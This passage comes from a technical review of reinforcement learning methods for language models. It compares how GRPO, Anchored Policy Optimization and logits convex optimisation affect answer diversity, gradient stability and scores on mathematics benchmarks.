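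Real groups are small, so the average hides an important difference. A right method with a probability of 0.02 is absent from 85% of groups of eight. In those groups, raising the probability of the other right answers lowers that of the rare method, which recovers only in the few groups that include it. Pushing down a common wrong answer affects the rare method much more evenly across groups. Training on wrong answers alone may therefore preserve variety mainly because it depends less on which right answers happen to appear.

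### Anchoring the alternatives

*Anchored Policy Optimization* attributes the loss of variety to a feedback loop. Raising the probability of one correct path lowers the probability of the alternatives, and squeezing then moves probability from wrong answers to the tokens that are already most likely. An alternative that becomes too rare to sample does not recover.

The method changes the updates on wrong answers. For a sampled token $y$, training lowers

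$$\lambda\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} - \frac{\beta}{Z}\sum_{k\in S}\pi_\theta(k)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that sampled the answer, and $S$ contains the reference model's eight most likely tokens, leaving out $y$. $Z$ is their total probability under the reference model. The first term lowers the probability of the mistake, and the second raises the probability of these alternatives. The default settings are $\lambda = 1.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

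The researchers chose eight tokens after checking Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 MATH problems. The next token of the reference solution was the model's most probable token 83.8% of the time and among its eight most probable 97.5% of the time. When the most probable token differs from the reference, it may still start an equally valid step in different words, so these results don't support the researchers' conclusion that following only the most probable token would eliminate about 16% of valid paths.

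The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. $K$ is 256 for the three smaller sets and 16 for the others.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@K |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 77.0% |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 76.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 44.5% | 75.1% |
| Negative sample reinforcement | 48.6% | 77.4% |
| Anchored policy optimisation | 50.7% | 78.1% |

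The comparison with Zhu and colleagues' approach uses negative sample reinforcement, which is described as re-weighting and so may still use some right answers. Its Pass@K was slightly higher than under GRPO, although most of the difference amounts to one question on AIME 2024. If negative pushes were the main cause of lost variety, emphasising them should have reduced Pass@K.

GRPO had reduced this model's variety only slightly. The loss was much larger for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose Pass@K fell from 55.1% to 43.8%. Anchoring raised it only to 47.1%. On one benchmark, anchoring also raised the Llama model's average token entropy from 0.405 to 0.485.

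Removing the pull while keeping the other changes lowered Pass@1 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 50.7% to 48.9%, so the pull seems to help. It is less clear whether it helps by countering squeezing. Like squeezing, the pull raises the logit of each token in $S$ in proportion to that token's current probability, so a valid alternative that has become very rare gets very little help. The main difference from squeezing is that the pull gives no help to tokens outside the reference model's top eight.

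### Unstable gradients

*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) examines instability in PPO, which uses the same ratio and cut-off as GRPO. For a token with a negative advantage $A$, the size of the push on its logit is

$$|A|\,\frac{\pi_\theta(1-\pi_\theta)}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

Unlike the push in SFT, this one can grow as training lowers the token's probability. If that probability starts at 0.9, the push rises from $0.10|A|$ to $0.22|A|$ by the time the probability reaches 0.72, where a lower limit of 0.8 on the ratio would stop the push. In the researchers' PPO runs, tokens with negative advantages dominated the updates. After about 6,000 steps, the gradients began to oscillate, the probability of sampled tokens dropped, entropy rose sharply and accuracy declined.

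Their alternative, logits convex optimisation (LCO), sets a target for each logit and trains the model towards it:

$$z^* = z_{\text{old}} + \frac{A}{\beta}$$

This is the optimal policy for a KL penalty, applied to one token at a time. The loss is convex in the logits, so the gradient shrinks as the model approaches its target.

LCO was designed for stability, but it should also prevent squeezing. If only the sampled token has a known advantage, the targets for all other logits are their current values. In the earlier four-answer example, with $A = -1$ and $\beta = 1$, the probability of the unlikely, penalised answer falls from 0.0001 to 0.00004, and that of the most likely answer rises only from 0.6 to 0.60004. A single negative step on the log-probability had raised the latter to 0.68.

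On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the version of LCO that matches probabilities scored 73.2% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 67.8% for PPO and 67.6% for GRPO. This comparison favours LCO because it received an advantage for every token in the vocabulary from a larger DPO-trained model. But distillation from the same larger model reached only 67.7%, so the extra information doesn't explain the whole gain. With only right-or-wrong rewards, LCO scored 61.4% on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 56.2% for GRPO. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the scores were 46.2% and 44.7%, a difference within the variation between runs.

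### Which predictions carried over

Of the explanations developed for DPO, the one based on similarity between answers applies best to reinforcement learning. It predicted that steps shared by right and wrong answers would limit how much training raises the probability of the right ones, even when the model wrote every answer itself. The token-sparing test confirmed this for single updates.

The prediction that sampling weakens squeezing is plausible but largely untested. None of these studies tracked the most likely tokens during GRPO training, as Ren and Sutherland did for DPO, to measure how much probability those tokens gained from negative gradients.

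Predictions became more concentrated in only some of the reinforcement learning experiments, although negative gradients were expected to have this effect. Entropy fell during ordinary GRPO on mathematics but rose before the search agents and PPO collapsed. Both outcomes are possible under the softmax formulas, but the formulas don't determine which will dominate in a long training run, where upward pushes, shared parameters and growing gradients also matter.
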